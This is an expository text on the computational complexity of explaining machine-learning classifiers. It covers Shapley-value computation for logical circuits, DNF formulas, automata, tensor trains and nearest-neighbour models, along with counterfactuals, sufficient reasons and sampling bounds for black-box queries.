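$$\textit{guidelines}\ \text{AND}\ \bigl(\textit{deep}\ \text{OR}\ (\text{NOT}\ \textit{deep}\ \text{AND}\ \textit{framework}\ \text{AND}\ \textit{applications})\bigr).$$

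The circuit is decomposable, meaning that the inputs of each AND gate share no features. It is also deterministic, meaning that no two inputs of an OR gate can be true at once. Leaving out "NOT deep" would not change any decision, but a paper could then satisfy both inputs of the OR gate, so the circuit would no longer be deterministic.

If the features are independent, these properties let us compute the average output gate by gate. Probabilities multiply at a decomposable AND gate and add at a deterministic OR gate. If each feature is 1 with probability 1/2, the OR gate is true with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, and the conference accepts 5/16 of all possible papers.

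For Shapley values, each gate needs one number per coalition size instead of a single probability. If a gate depends on $m$ features, then for each $k$ from 0 to $m$ we add up the gate's average value over all sets of $k$ known features. We store these totals as the coefficients of a polynomial in $z$.

| Gate | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| A feature with probability $p$ and present value $e$ | $p+ez$ |
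| NOT $A$, where $A$ has $m$ features | $(1+z)^m-A(z)$ |
| $A$ OR $B$ | $A(z)+B(z)$ |
| $A$ AND $B$ | $A(z)\,B(z)$ |

Multiplying the polynomials at an AND gate is a convolution, which pairs each set of $k_1$ features from one input with each set of $k-k_1$ features from the other. The rule for OR gates requires both inputs to depend on the same features. If one input lacks $j$ of the features that the other depends on, we first multiply its polynomial by $(1+z)^j$.

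Take a paper that follows the guidelines and has a new framework and nice applications but no deep result. To score its framework, we run the algorithm once with that feature fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. The first run gives these polynomials:

| Part of the circuit | Polynomial with the framework fixed at 1 |
|---|---|
| *deep* | $\tfrac12$ |
| NOT *deep* AND *applications* | $(\tfrac12+z)^2$ |
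| The OR gate | $\tfrac12(1+z)+(\tfrac12+z)^2=\tfrac34+\tfrac32z+z^2$ |
| The whole circuit | $(\tfrac12+z)(\tfrac34+\tfrac32z+z^2)=\tfrac38+\tfrac32z+2z^2+z^3$ |

The second run gives $\tfrac14+\tfrac34z+\tfrac12z^2$, so the difference is $\tfrac18+\tfrac34z+\tfrac32z^2+z^3$. Weighting its coefficients by the Shapley weights 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4 gives 15/32. We halve this because an unknown framework already equals 1 with probability 1/2, so the score is 15/64. The applications also score 15/64, the guidelines score 23/64, and the missing deep result scores −9/64. The scores add up to 1 − 5/16 = 11/16.

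For a circuit with $C$ connections and $n$ features, the gate-by-gate algorithm takes on the order of $Cn^2$ arithmetic operations per score. The general conversion from averages to Shapley values would also work, but it magnifies rounding errors, whereas this algorithm computes the coefficients directly.

Every decision tree is a circuit of this kind. A node that tests $x$ becomes (NOT $x$ AND $D_0$) OR ($x$ AND $D_1$), where $D_0$ and $D_1$ are the circuits for its two branches. The OR is deterministic because $x$ cannot have both values, and the ANDs are decomposable if no path tests $x$ twice. The same translation works for decision diagrams, in which branches can merge. Merging can make diagrams much smaller than trees. For the rule "accept if at least 51 of 101 features equal 1", a tree needs at least $2^{51}$ leaves. A diagram can merge all nodes reached after the same numbers of ones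 and zeros, so it needs only 51 × 51 = 2,601 test nodes.

Arenas and colleagues also extend the algorithm to features with any finite number of values, using inputs such as "colour = red" in place of yes/no features.

### Why both properties are necessary

A circuit with only one of the two properties can have #P-hard Shapley values, even under the uniform distribution. Arenas and colleagues prove this with De Morgan's laws, which express AND and OR in terms of each other:

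$$A\ \text{AND}\ B=\text{NOT}(\text{NOT}\ A\ \text{OR}\ \text{NOT}\ B),\qquad A\ \text{OR}\ B=\text{NOT}(\text{NOT}\ A\ \text{AND}\ \text{NOT}\ B).$$

We can use the first law to remove every AND gate from any circuit, which makes it trivially decomposable, or the second to remove every OR gate, which makes it trivially deterministic. Circuits required to have only one of these properties can therefore still represent any logical formula. Counting the inputs that such formulas accept is #P-hard, so by local accuracy, computing their Shapley values is #P-hard too.

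Rewriting OR gates can also help. In the lender's formula, $x_1$ AND ($x_2$ OR $x_3$), the OR is not deterministic because both of its inputs can be true. If we replace it using the second law, the circuit has no OR gates, and the inputs to each AND gate still share no features. This works for every formula that mentions each feature only once, so their Shapley values are always easy to compute when the features are independent, but difficulties arise when features repeat.

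### Formulas in disjunctive form

Multiplying out the lender's formula gives

$$(x_1\ \text{AND}\ x_2)\ \text{OR}\ (x_1\ \text{AND}\ x_3).$$

This formula is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which means it is an OR of terms, where each term is an AND of features or their negations. DNF formulas are decomposable but usually not deterministic. This one is not deterministic because an applicant with all three features satisfies both terms.

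Counting the accepted inputs of a DNF formula exactly is #P-hard, but Karp, Luby and Madras published a fast randomized approximation scheme in 1989. It uses sampling to correct for overlaps between terms. We pick a term with probability proportional to the number of inputs that satisfy it, then pick one of those inputs at random. We record a success if no earlier term accepts it. Each of the lender's two terms accepts two inputs, for a total of four, and three quarters of the samples succeed, so the estimate approaches 4 × 3/4 = 3. With $t$ terms, at least one sample in $t$ succeeds on average, so a moderate number of samples gives a good estimate.

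Arenas and colleagues prove that Shapley values have no such scheme for DNF formulas unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms could solve every NP problem. The simplest version of their proof adds a new feature $x$ to a DNF formula $F$, forming $F$ OR $x$, and scores $x$ for an input where $x=1$. Knowing that $x=1$ makes acceptance certain, so the score of $x$ is zero if $F$ alone accepts every input, and positive otherwise. Deciding whether a DNF formula accepts every input is coNP-complete, because its negation is an AND of ORs, the standard form for satisfiability problems. Even an estimate with a guaranteed relative error of at most 99% would decide it, since it would be zero exactly when the score is zero.

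The score of $x$ depends on the inputs that $F$ rejects, but the approximation scheme estimates how many inputs $F$ accepts. If a formula rejects only one input in $2^{100}$, we cannot tell whether it rejects any from even an excellent estimate of the number it accepts.

This proof doesn't apply to formulas without negations, since it is easy to tell whether they accept every input. Arenas and colleagues show that Shapley values for these formulas are still hard to approximate, even if each term has at most two features. They start with a graph and write one term for each pair of vertices not joined by an edge. The formula then rejects an input exactly when the selected vertices form a clique.

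The lender's formula corresponds to a graph with three vertices in which only 2 and 3 are connected. It rejects five inputs, which match the five cliques $\emptyset$, {1}, {2}, {3} and {2,3}. Suppose the lender now also accepts every existing customer. For a customer who has all three original features, customer status has a score of 29/192. In general, the score of the added feature is a weighted count of cliques:

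$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)}\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\cdot\frac{\text{number of cliques containing }S}{2^{n-|S|}}.$$

It is NP-hard to distinguish graphs that have a clique of $m$ vertices from graphs whose cliques all have at most $m/3$ vertices. The proof turns this gap into a large difference in scores by replacing each vertex with $r$ copies, and connecting these copies to each other and to all copies of the vertex's neighbours. A clique of $m$ vertices then produces at least $2^{mr}$ cliques. With $r=n^2$, the scores in the two cases differ by such a large factor that approximating the score within any fixed percentage is enough to tell them apart.

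For a graph with 10 vertices and $m=6$, this means distinguishing scores above $2^{-411}$ from scores below $2^{-591}$. The difference is too small to matter to someone reading an explanation, and sampling can still estimate scores to within a small absolute error.

The result also holds for ANDs of two-feature ORs, such as the formula for guards on roads. This is because negating a model only reverses the signs of its Shapley values, and swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 for every feature leaves them unchanged.

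### Which feature has the higher score?

Arenas and colleagues prove that ranking features by Shapley value, without computing the values, is also intractable. Unless NP = RP, no fast randomized algorithm can reliably decide which of two features in a DNF formula has the higher value, even if the formula has no negations and at most three features per term.

The proof shows that an algorithm for comparing scores could also approximate them. It uses a series of reference graphs, each with $t$ isolated vertices and $n-t$ vertices that are all connected to each other. Their clique scores, as defined by the formula above, are easy to compute:

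$$\frac{t}{n(n+1)2^n}+\frac{1}{(t+1)2^{t+1}}.$$

To compare a graph $G$ with a reference graph $H$, we combine their DNF formulas $F_G$ and $F_H$ into

$$(F_H\ \text{AND}\ x)\ \text{OR}\ (F_G\ \text{AND}\ y).$$

For the input with $x=y=0$ and every other feature equal to 1, the score of $y$ minus the score of $x$ equals the clique score of $G$ minus that of $H$. Comparing $G$ with each reference graph therefore places $G$'s clique score between two known values. Their midpoint is within 90% of the true score, which is close enough to solve the clique problem.

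As with approximation, the hard cases can involve tiny scores. If two features' scores differ noticeably, sampling can usually determine which is higher.

### Satisfying one term or breaking all of them

For DNF formulas, the difficulty of finding the smallest change depends on the current decision. Satisfying any one term turns a rejection into an acceptance, so we count how many features have the wrong value for each term and choose the term with the fewest. Someone with only a guarantor has two wrong values for ($x_1$ AND $x_2$) but only one for ($x_1$ AND $x_3$), so the smallest change is to gain an income.

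To turn an acceptance into a rejection, we have to make every term false. For the applicant (1,1,1), this means setting at least one feature in each term to 0. A set that includes at least one feature from every term is called a hitting set, and finding a smallest one is NP-hard. In the lender's formula, the subset-minimal hitting sets are {1} and {2,3}. If every term has two features, we can treat features as vertices and terms as edges, and the problem becomes vertex cover. For formulas with negations, even deciding whether any change leads to rejection is NP-complete.

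Sufficient reasons have the opposite pattern. If the formula has no negations, the features in any true term guarantee acceptance, so the shortest true term is a smallest sufficient reason. To guarantee a rejection, we have to fix at least one missing feature from every term as missing, which is a hitting-set problem again.

| Current decision of a DNF formula without negations | Smallest change | Smallest sufficient reason |
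|---|---|---|
| Reject | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Accept | NP-hard | Polynomial |

*Interpretable DNFs* (2025) relates interpretability to $k$-DNF formulas, whose terms have at most $k$ features. Whenever such a formula accepts an input, the decision has a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features. But finding the smallest change to the input that flips a decision and approximating Shapley values are hard even for $k=2$.

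*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) compares model classes on nine explanation and verification problems. All nine are tractable for decision trees, but none are for DNF formulas. A problem counts as intractable even if it is hard only for accepted inputs, so this kind of classification can hide that a problem is easy for rejected inputs.

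The method of choosing the term that needs the fewest changes extends to decomposable circuits in which NOT applies only to single features. *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* (2021) calls this form DNNF, for decomposable negation normal form. We give each feature or negated feature a value of 0 if it is already true and 1 if it is false. An OR gate takes the smallest value among its inputs, and an AND gate adds its inputs' values. This finds the smallest change that makes the circuit accept, and it doesn't require the circuit to be deterministic.

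If the circuit is also deterministic, the other direction becomes easy too. In *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2020) compute Shapley values by counting the accepted inputs that agree with the input being explained in exactly $k$ features. These counts also give the size of the smallest change that alters the classification, by the earlier argument about counts at each distance.

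Finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason for such a circuit is also easy, because counting accepted completions shows whether a set of features fixes the decision. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is still NP-hard, because it is NP-hard for decision trees, which are a special case of these circuits.

### Weighted automata

A weighted automaton reads a sequence of symbols and updates a short list of numbers at each step by multiplying it by a matrix. Suppose a lender records each month's payment as paid or missed, and its model counts how often one missed payment directly follows another. An automaton can compute this with three numbers: a constant 1, a number that is 1 if the last payment was missed, and the count so far. If $A_s$ is the matrix for symbol $s$, the output for a sequence $w$ of length $L$ is

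$$f(w)=\alpha^{\mathsf T}A_{w_1}A_{w_2}\cdots A_{w_L}\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ contains the initial numbers and $\beta$ selects the output.

Marzouk and colleagues obtain their polynomial-time results for interventional SHAP by running two automata side by side: the model and a hidden Markov model that describes the population. The probability of a sequence under a hidden Markov model is also a product of matrices, with a matrix $P_s$ for each symbol $s$. The combined automaton uses the Kronecker product $\otimes$, which keeps one number for every pair of numbers from the two lists. With three numbers for the payment model and two hidden states for the population, the combined automaton's matrices are 6 by 6.

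At each position $i$, there are two cases. If the symbol is unknown, the model reads the same symbol as the population automaton. If the symbol is known, the model reads the applicant's symbol $x_i$, whatever the population automaton reads. The corresponding matrices are

$$U_i=\sum_sP_s\otimes A_s,\qquad K_i=\sum_sP_s\otimes A_{x_i}.$$

As before, the product of the factors $U_i+zK_i$ over all positions is a sum over all sets of known symbols. To score one position, we replace its factor with $K_i-U_i$ and add up the coefficients of the powers of $z$, each multiplied by its Shapley weight.

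For the sequence (missed, missed, paid), if each month is independently missed or paid with probability 1/2, the scores are 3/8, 1/2 and −3/8. The second month scores highest because it can form a pair with either neighbour. If missed payments tend to come in runs, the matrices $P_s$ change, but the number of steps stays the same.

The method applies to yes/no decisions if an automaton can produce them directly. For example, the lender could reject anyone who misses two payments in a row, which an automaton can check by storing whether this has happened. But comparing the output of an arbitrary weighted automaton with a threshold can make the problem hard again, since linear models are a special case. Recurrent networks with linear updates and no ReLU units are also weighted automata.

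### Tensor trains and parallel computation

A classifier with $n$ yes/no features is a table with $2^n$ entries and one index per feature. A table with several indices is a tensor, and a tensor network represents a large tensor by many small ones, linked by sums over shared indices. In a tensor train, the small tensors form a chain, and the output for each input is a product of matrices, one per feature. The matrices can differ from one position to the next, unlike in a weighted automaton.

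The lender's rule has a short tensor train:

$$f(x)=\begin{pmatrix}x_1&-x_1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1-x_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1-x_3\end{pmatrix}=x_1-x_1(1-x_2)(1-x_3).$$

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) prove in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* that interventional SHAP is #P-hard for general tensor networks, because these can represent any logical formula compactly. If both the model and the population are tensor trains, the Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time. With polynomially many processors working in parallel, the time is polylogarithmic, meaning it grows like a power of $\log n$.

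The speedup is possible because we can group the factors of a matrix product in any way. We can multiply 1,000 matrices in ten rounds by multiplying neighbouring pairs at the same time, then neighbouring pairs of the results, and so on, rather than working from left to right. Each multiplication of two matrices is also easy to divide among processors.

The same result covers decision trees, linear regression, linear recurrent networks and ensembles that add up the outputs of their trees, since all of these can be written as tensor trains of polynomial size. The number of processors needed could be a serious obstacle in practice, because the construction uses a separate tensor train for the Shapley weights, and its matrices have about $n^2$ rows and columns for $n$ features. With 1,000 features, each matrix has about a million rows and columns, although most of the entries are zero.

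### Narrow and shallow networks

Tensor trains also help show what makes binarized neural networks hard to explain. In these networks, weights and unit outputs are either −1 or +1, so each unit checks whether at least $R$ of its inputs match their weights.

Shapley values are easy to compute for a single unit of this kind when the features are independent, because the unit is a weighted threshold with small weights. The problem is hard even for binarized networks limited to two layers. A unit with $R=1$ computes an OR, and a unit that requires all its inputs to match computes an AND, so two layers can represent any AND of ORs, for which computing Shapley values is #P-hard.

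Limiting its width does. Marzouk and colleagues translate a binarized network with $D$ layers and at most $W$ units per layer into a tensor train, in time

$$R^W\cdot\text{poly}(D,n),$$

where $R$ is now the largest threshold of any unit. To see where $R^W$ comes from, imagine reading the features one at a time and counting the matches for each unit in the first layer. Each count can stop at $R$, so there are about $R^W$ combinations to keep track of. After the last feature, the combination determines the output of the first layer and thus of the whole network, however deep it is.

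The threshold $R$ never needs to be much larger than $n$, so the time is polynomial for any fixed width, although the exponent grows with $W$. If $R$ is small too, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable. With $R=10$, four units per layer give about 10,000 combinations, but 50 units give about $10^{50}$, so the method is practical only for very narrow networks.

We can also use the same combinations of counts to find the smallest change that reverses the decision. For each combination, we store the minimum number of features that must change to reach it. After the last feature, we choose the combination that requires the fewest changes among those that give the opposite decision.

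### The cost of compiling a model

Wider networks sometimes have compact circuits too. Compiling a model means translating it into an equivalent circuit of a convenient form, which leaves the explanations unchanged.

Compiling can't be fast for all networks unless #P-hard counting problems are easy, because counting is easy once we have a deterministic and decomposable circuit. Compilation can take a long time, produce a huge circuit, or both. Even DNF formulas can be hard to compile. We can make the lender's formula deterministic by changing its second term to ($x_1$ AND NOT $x_2$ AND $x_3$), but separating many overlapping terms this way can produce exponentially many new ones.

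In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) compile such networks starting from single units. As with the table of partial sums for linear models, their algorithm for a unit takes pseudo-polynomial time, so it is fast if the weights are small whole numbers. In experiments, they obtained compact circuits for some networks. Two networks they compiled, trained on the same handwritten digits, were both very accurate, but one withstood changes to the input much better than the other.

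Compilation is most useful when a lender has to explain many decisions, because the lender can use the same circuit for all of them. In *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, Bertossi and León (2023) compiled a binary network into a deterministic and decomposable circuit and applied the gate-by-gate algorithm. Computing Shapley values from the circuit was much faster than computing them directly from the network.

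## Nearest-neighbour classifiers

A $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training data and has no trained parameters. To classify a new input, it finds the $k$ closest stored points and returns the label that most of them have. With one neighbour and yes/no features, three stored applicants are enough to represent the lender's rule: one accepted, with features (1,1,1), and two rejected, with (0,0,0) and (0,1,1). Someone with an income and a home but no guarantor differs from the accepted applicant in one feature and from each rejected applicant in two, so the lender accepts her.

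We can justify a nearest-neighbour classifier's decision by pointing to the neighbours, so many people consider these classifiers self-explanatory. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) object that the neighbours can be too complex to interpret. The nearest neighbour of a handwritten digit is just another picture with 784 pixels. A counterfactual is more specific. In their example, changing 13 pixels turns a 4 into a 9.

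How hard it is to compute the closest counterfactual depends mainly on the classifier's distance measure. In the results below, $k$ is odd, and a tie between stored points counts in favour of acceptance.

### Euclidean distance

Suppose the features are numerical, $k=1$, and the classifier uses Euclidean (straight-line) distance. An input $z$ is at least as close to an accepted point $a$ as to a rejected point $r$ if

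$$\|z-a\|^2\le\|z-r\|^2,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad 2(a-r)\cdot z\ \ge\ \|a\|^2-\|r\|^2.$$

The terms $\|z\|^2$ cancel, which leaves a linear inequality. The inputs closer to $a$ than to any rejected point therefore form a region with flat faces, at most one per rejected point. We find the point of this region closest to a rejected applicant by minimizing a sum of squares subject to linear inequalities. This is a convex quadratic program, which takes polynomial time to solve. We solve one for each accepted point and keep the closest result.

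Suppose a lender measures income and savings in tens of thousands. It has rejected applicants at (0,0) and (4,0), and accepted applicants at (4,4) and (0,8). A new applicant at (1,0) is closest to (0,0), so the lender rejects her. To be at least as close to (4,4) as to both rejected points, her income and savings must add up to at least 4, and her savings must be at least 2.

| Change to the applicant (1,0) | Result | Distance | Decision |
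|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest move to savings of 2 | (1, 2) | 2 | Reject |
| Shortest move to a total of 4 | (2.5, 1.5) | 2.12 | Reject |
| Move to the corner where the two boundaries meet | (2, 2) | 2.24 | Accept |
| Move straight towards (4,4) | (2.5, 2) | 2.5 | Accept |

The closest counterfactual is the corner (2,2). Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, point out that earlier work wrongly assumed that the closest counterfactual lies on a straight line to a stored point of the other class. The number of corners in a region can grow exponentially with the number of features, but a quadratic program finds the right one without listing them all.

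The other accepted point, (0,8), requires savings of at least 4, which is already a move of 4, so we can skip its quadratic program. Wang and colleagues use bounds of this kind on MNIST, where each image has about 54,000 stored images of other digits. On average, they solved only 2.53 programs per image, which took 8.3 seconds in total. Moving straight towards a nearby image of another digit gave changes that were 24% larger than necessary.

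The problem stays easy if we measure the applicant's change differently, for example by adding up the changes to all features, as long as the classifier still uses Euclidean distance. The regions still have flat faces, and we can use linear programming instead of quadratic programming.

With three neighbours, the classifier accepts an input if two accepted points are at least as close to it as every rejected point, with at most one exception. Each choice of two accepted points and one rejected point to exempt gives a region with flat faces. For $n$ stored points and $k$ neighbours, the number of regions grows like $n^k$, as Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) note in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*. This is polynomial for any fixed $k$, but a thousand points have more than eight trillion sets of five neighbours.

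Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in $k$, so an algorithm whose exponent doesn't grow with $k$ is unlikely. If $k$ is part of the input, the problem is NP-complete. They encode each vertex of a graph as an accepted point, all equally far from the origin. Two points are this same distance apart if an edge connects their vertices, and slightly farther apart otherwise. The classifier also has $m$ rejected points at or very near the origin and uses $2m-1$ neighbours. An input at the origin must move until it is as close to $m$ accepted points as to a rejected one before it is accepted. It has to move least when the $m$ points are close together, which means their vertices form a clique.

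For larger $k$, we can still compute bounds on the size of the smallest change. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues with images of zeros and eights, the average size was between 2.27 and 2.49 for one neighbour, and between 2.18 and 3.79 for nine. The lower bound takes no longer to compute for nine neighbours than for one, but the wider gap shows that it is less informative.

### Other distances

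Manhattan distance adds up the differences in all features. The classifier's decision boundaries bend under this distance, and finding the closest counterfactual is NP-complete even when the classifier stores only one point of each class.

Suppose a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier that uses L1 distance stores the accepted point (5, 2, 2) and the rejected point (4.5, 1.75, 1.75), and the input is (0, 0, 0). The input is at distance 9 from the accepted point and 8 from the rejected one, so a counterfactual has to close a gap of 1. Raising the first feature to 4.5 brings the input equally closer to both points and leaves the gap unchanged. Raising it further to 5 brings the input 0.5 closer to the accepted point and 0.5 farther from the rejected one, which closes the gap with a total change of 5. Raising either of the other two features to 2 closes half the gap, so raising both closes it with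 a total change of 4. The closest counterfactual is therefore (0, 2, 2).

Each feature thus has a weight and a gain, and we need the set with the smallest total weight that has enough total gain. This is a knapsack problem, which Barceló and colleagues use to prove hardness. As with perceptrons, the proof relies on numbers with many digits.

For yes/no features, the distance between two points is the Hamming distance, which is the number of features in which they differ. Finding the closest counterfactual is NP-complete here too, for every fixed odd $k$. The proof is a reduction from vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether a graph has a set of at most a given number of vertices that touches every edge.

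A one-neighbour classifier can encode the vertex covers of a graph. Each input is a set of vertices, written as a binary vector with 1 for each vertex in the set. The classifier stores one accepted point, (1,…,1), and, for each edge, a rejected point with 0 at the edge's two ends and 1 everywhere else. An input is at least as close to the accepted point as to an edge's rejected point exactly when it contains at least one end of that edge. If ties are accepted, the classifier therefore accepts exactly the vertex covers, and the closest accepted input to (0,…,0) is a smallest vertex cover.

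With Euclidean distance and features that can take any value, the closest accepted input is easy to find, but a smallest contrastive reason is NP-hard to find. The same stored points show why. If all three towns are connected, the closest accepted input to (0,0,0) is again (½,½,½), which changes every feature. To change as few features as possible, we have to change at least one end of every road, so we again need a smallest vertex cover.

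It is still unknown whether closest counterfactuals are easy to find under any other distance in the same family, such as the one that adds up cubes instead of squares. Approximation can be hard too, because Artelt and colleagues' inapproximability result for neural networks also covers nearest-neighbour models.

### Sufficient reasons

When the classifier uses one neighbour, we can quickly check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason under all three distances. With Manhattan or Hamming distance, we keep the features in the set fixed and copy the rest from each stored point of the opposite class in turn. If the decision stays the same for every resulting input, the set is sufficient. This works because copying a feature from a stored point reduces the distance to that point by at least as much as it reduces the distance to any other point.

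To check whether income and a home are sufficient for the lender's applicant (1,1,1), we copy the guarantor feature from each of the two rejected points. This gives (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), both of which the lender accepts, so {1,2} is sufficient. Income alone is not sufficient, because copying the other two features from (0,0,0) gives (1,0,0), which the lender rejects.

With three neighbours, an input may have to be close to two stored points at once, and these can require opposite values for the free features. Take positive whole numbers $v_1,\dots,v_n$ and use Manhattan distance. Store accepted points at $(0,\dots,0)$ and $(2v_1,\dots,2v_n)$, and two rejected points at $(v_1,\dots,v_n)$. The classifier accepts an input only if it is at least as close to both accepted points as to the rejected ones. It is enough to consider inputs whose features are all 0 or $2v_i$, and such an input works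 exactly when it splits the numbers into two groups with equal sums. Checking whether the rejection holds for every input therefore solves number partitioning. (Barceló and colleagues add a few features to avoid storing the same point twice.)

| Problem | Numerical features, Euclidean | Numerical features, Manhattan | Yes/no features, Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest counterfactual | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
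| Checking a sufficient reason, $k=1$ | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Checking a sufficient reason, $k\ge3$ | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason, $k=1$ | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason, $k\ge3$ | NP-complete | NP-hard | Sigma-2-complete |

These results assume a fixed $k$ and two classes. With one neighbour, additional classes make no difference, because we can merge all the classes other than the predicted one. With three or more neighbours, the Euclidean algorithm for counterfactuals extends to any fixed number of classes, but its running time grows exponentially with that number.

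### Experiments with solvers

Barceló and colleagues tested exact solvers for one-nearest-neighbour classifiers on a 2020 laptop. They compared integer programming with a satisfiability solver on random data with yes/no features. The data had 50 to 350 features, with 500 to 2,000 stored points for integer programming and 300 to 900 for the satisfiability solver (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025, first version). Integer programming scaled much better, although it ran on eight threads and the satisfiability solver ran on one. They also computed Euclidean counterfactuals and subset-minimal sufficient reasons for MNIST images, using up to 1,000 stored images, and report that explanations took less than two minutes.

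These datasets are small for a nearest-neighbour classifier. The satisfiability encoding needs one constraint for each pair of an accepted and a rejected point. If one digit in the full MNIST training set is accepted and the rest are rejected, there are about 6,000 accepted points and 54,000 rejected ones, which gives about 324 million constraints. For Euclidean distance, Wang and colleagues use bounds that make the full training set manageable.

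### Shapley values of features

No published theorem seems to cover the Shapley values of features for nearest-neighbour classifiers, but it follows easily from results for other models that these values are hard to compute. *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map* (Čepek and Glišić, 2024) studies related problems for yes/no features, including counting accepted inputs.

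The classifier for guards accepts the same inputs as the neural network with one hidden unit per road, so computing its Shapley values is also #P-hard, even when the features are uniform and independent. Because the classifier represents an AND of two-feature ORs, the result of Arenas and colleagues implies that its Shapley values have no approximation scheme unless NP = RP.

Computing Shapley values for yes/no inputs is still #P-hard with Euclidean distance, even when the classifier stores only two points. This is because two points can represent any perceptron, and computing the Shapley values of a perceptron's decisions is #P-hard. To represent a perceptron, we store a point on the accepting side of its boundary as accepted and that point's mirror image across the boundary as rejected. For the lender's rule, (1,1,1) and (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) work. If the features can take any value, however,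 a single quadratic program finds the closest counterfactual for this two-point classifier.

With yes/no features and Hamming distance, Shapley values are easy to compute if the classifier stores only a few points. We can process the features one at a time, tracking the distance to each stored point, as in the table of partial sums for linear models. With $m$ stored points and $n$ features, there are at most $(n+1)^m$ combinations of distances, or about a million for three points and 100 features. If the features are independent, this gives the Shapley values of the decision for any $k$. It also gives the smallest change that flips the decision.

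### Shapley values of training points

Most search results for "Shapley values" and "nearest neighbours" are about a different problem, called data Shapley, in which the players are the stored points instead of the features. The value of a set of points is how well a classifier that stores only those points predicts test cases. Each point's score measures how much it contributes to that performance, which helps with finding bad data or dividing profits among the people who supplied the data.

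These scores are easy to compute for ordinary nearest-neighbour classifiers. Jia and colleagues published a fast exact algorithm in 2019, and according to *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024), it has become popular for valuing data. *Computing a Data Dividend* (2019) gives a similar method for majority votes. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) extends exact computation to regression with weighted neighbours.

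For one neighbour and one test case, we sort the $N$ records from nearest to farthest. Let $c_i$ be 1 if record $i$ has the correct label and 0 otherwise, and let an empty set have value 0. The farthest record matters only if it comes first in the random order, so its score is $c_N/N$. Swapping record $i$ for record $i+1$ can change the prediction only if none of the $i-1$ nearer records is present, which gives

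$$s_i=s_{i+1}+\frac{c_i-c_{i+1}}{i}.$$

One pass from the farthest record to the nearest therefore gives every score. Suppose that rejection was the correct decision for the applicant with an income of 1 and no savings. The four stored records, from nearest to farthest, are (0,0), (4,0), (4,4) and (0,8), and their scores are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. The two rejected records get equal credit for the correct prediction, but the scores don't measure how much the applicant's income or savings contributed to the decision.

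## Models that can only be queried

Many lenders buy credit scores from a company that keeps its model secret, and the owners of many large language models sell access only to the outputs. The exact methods in the previous sections require access to a model's tests, weights or gates. Without that access, we can only query the model on inputs we choose and look at its outputs.

Computing Shapley values directly from the formula takes $2^n$ queries for $n$ features, even under the baseline definition, which needs only one query for each set of known features. For 20 features, that is 1,048,576 queries, or about 17 minutes at a thousand per second. For 100 features, it is about $1.3\cdot10^{30}$ queries, which would take $4\cdot10^{19}$ years at the same speed. Sampling gives good estimates with far fewer queries, whatever the model, but no such shortcut exists for finding the smallest change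 that reverses a decision.

### Sampling orders of the features

We can estimate the Shapley value of feature $i$ by sampling random orders of the features and averaging the contributions $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, where $S$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in each order. The 2022 survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* credits Castro and colleagues with proposing this method for general games in 2009.

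Castro and colleagues derived their error bound from the central limit theorem, which is exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, obtained a bound for finite samples from Hoeffding's inequality. If $m$ independent samples all lie in an interval of length $r$, the probability that their average misses the true mean by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

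$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\right).$$

If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, each contribution lies between −1 and 1, so $r=2$. To keep the probability of a larger error below $\delta$, it is enough that

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability, this is about 74,000 samples, each taking two queries. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula. If we know a feature can only help, as income does for the lender, its contributions lie between 0 and 1, and a quarter as many samples are enough.

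The same bound holds for interventional SHAP, where $v(S)$ is an average over the data. We don't have to compute this average, because we can draw one random record for each order and use it to fill in the unknown features in both queries. The expected contribution is still the Shapley value, and each contribution still lies between −1 and 1.

To score all the features, Maleki and colleagues reveal them one at a time in each order and record each feature's contribution. Any of the $n$ estimates can fail, so we use a union bound, dividing the permitted failure probability $\delta$ by $n$, as *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) also does. This adds only $\ln n$ to the logarithm. The table shows how many queries baseline SHAP needs for all errors to be at most 0.01 with 95% probability.

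| Features | Every set | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.1 million |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 2.5 million |
| 100 | $1.3\cdot10^{30}$ | 16 million |

By this bound, sampling needs fewer queries than going through every set only when there are at least 22 features. Because the bound covers the worst possible model, many models need fewer samples than it requires.

### Absolute and relative error

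Computing Shapley values is #P-hard for neural networks and many other models. Sampling still works for all of them because its bound limits the absolute error, while the hardness results concern exact values or relative errors. To count a model's accepted inputs from its Shapley values, for example, we would need errors smaller than $2^{-n}$. For that accuracy, the bound requires more than $4^n$ samples, while trying every input takes $2^n$ queries.

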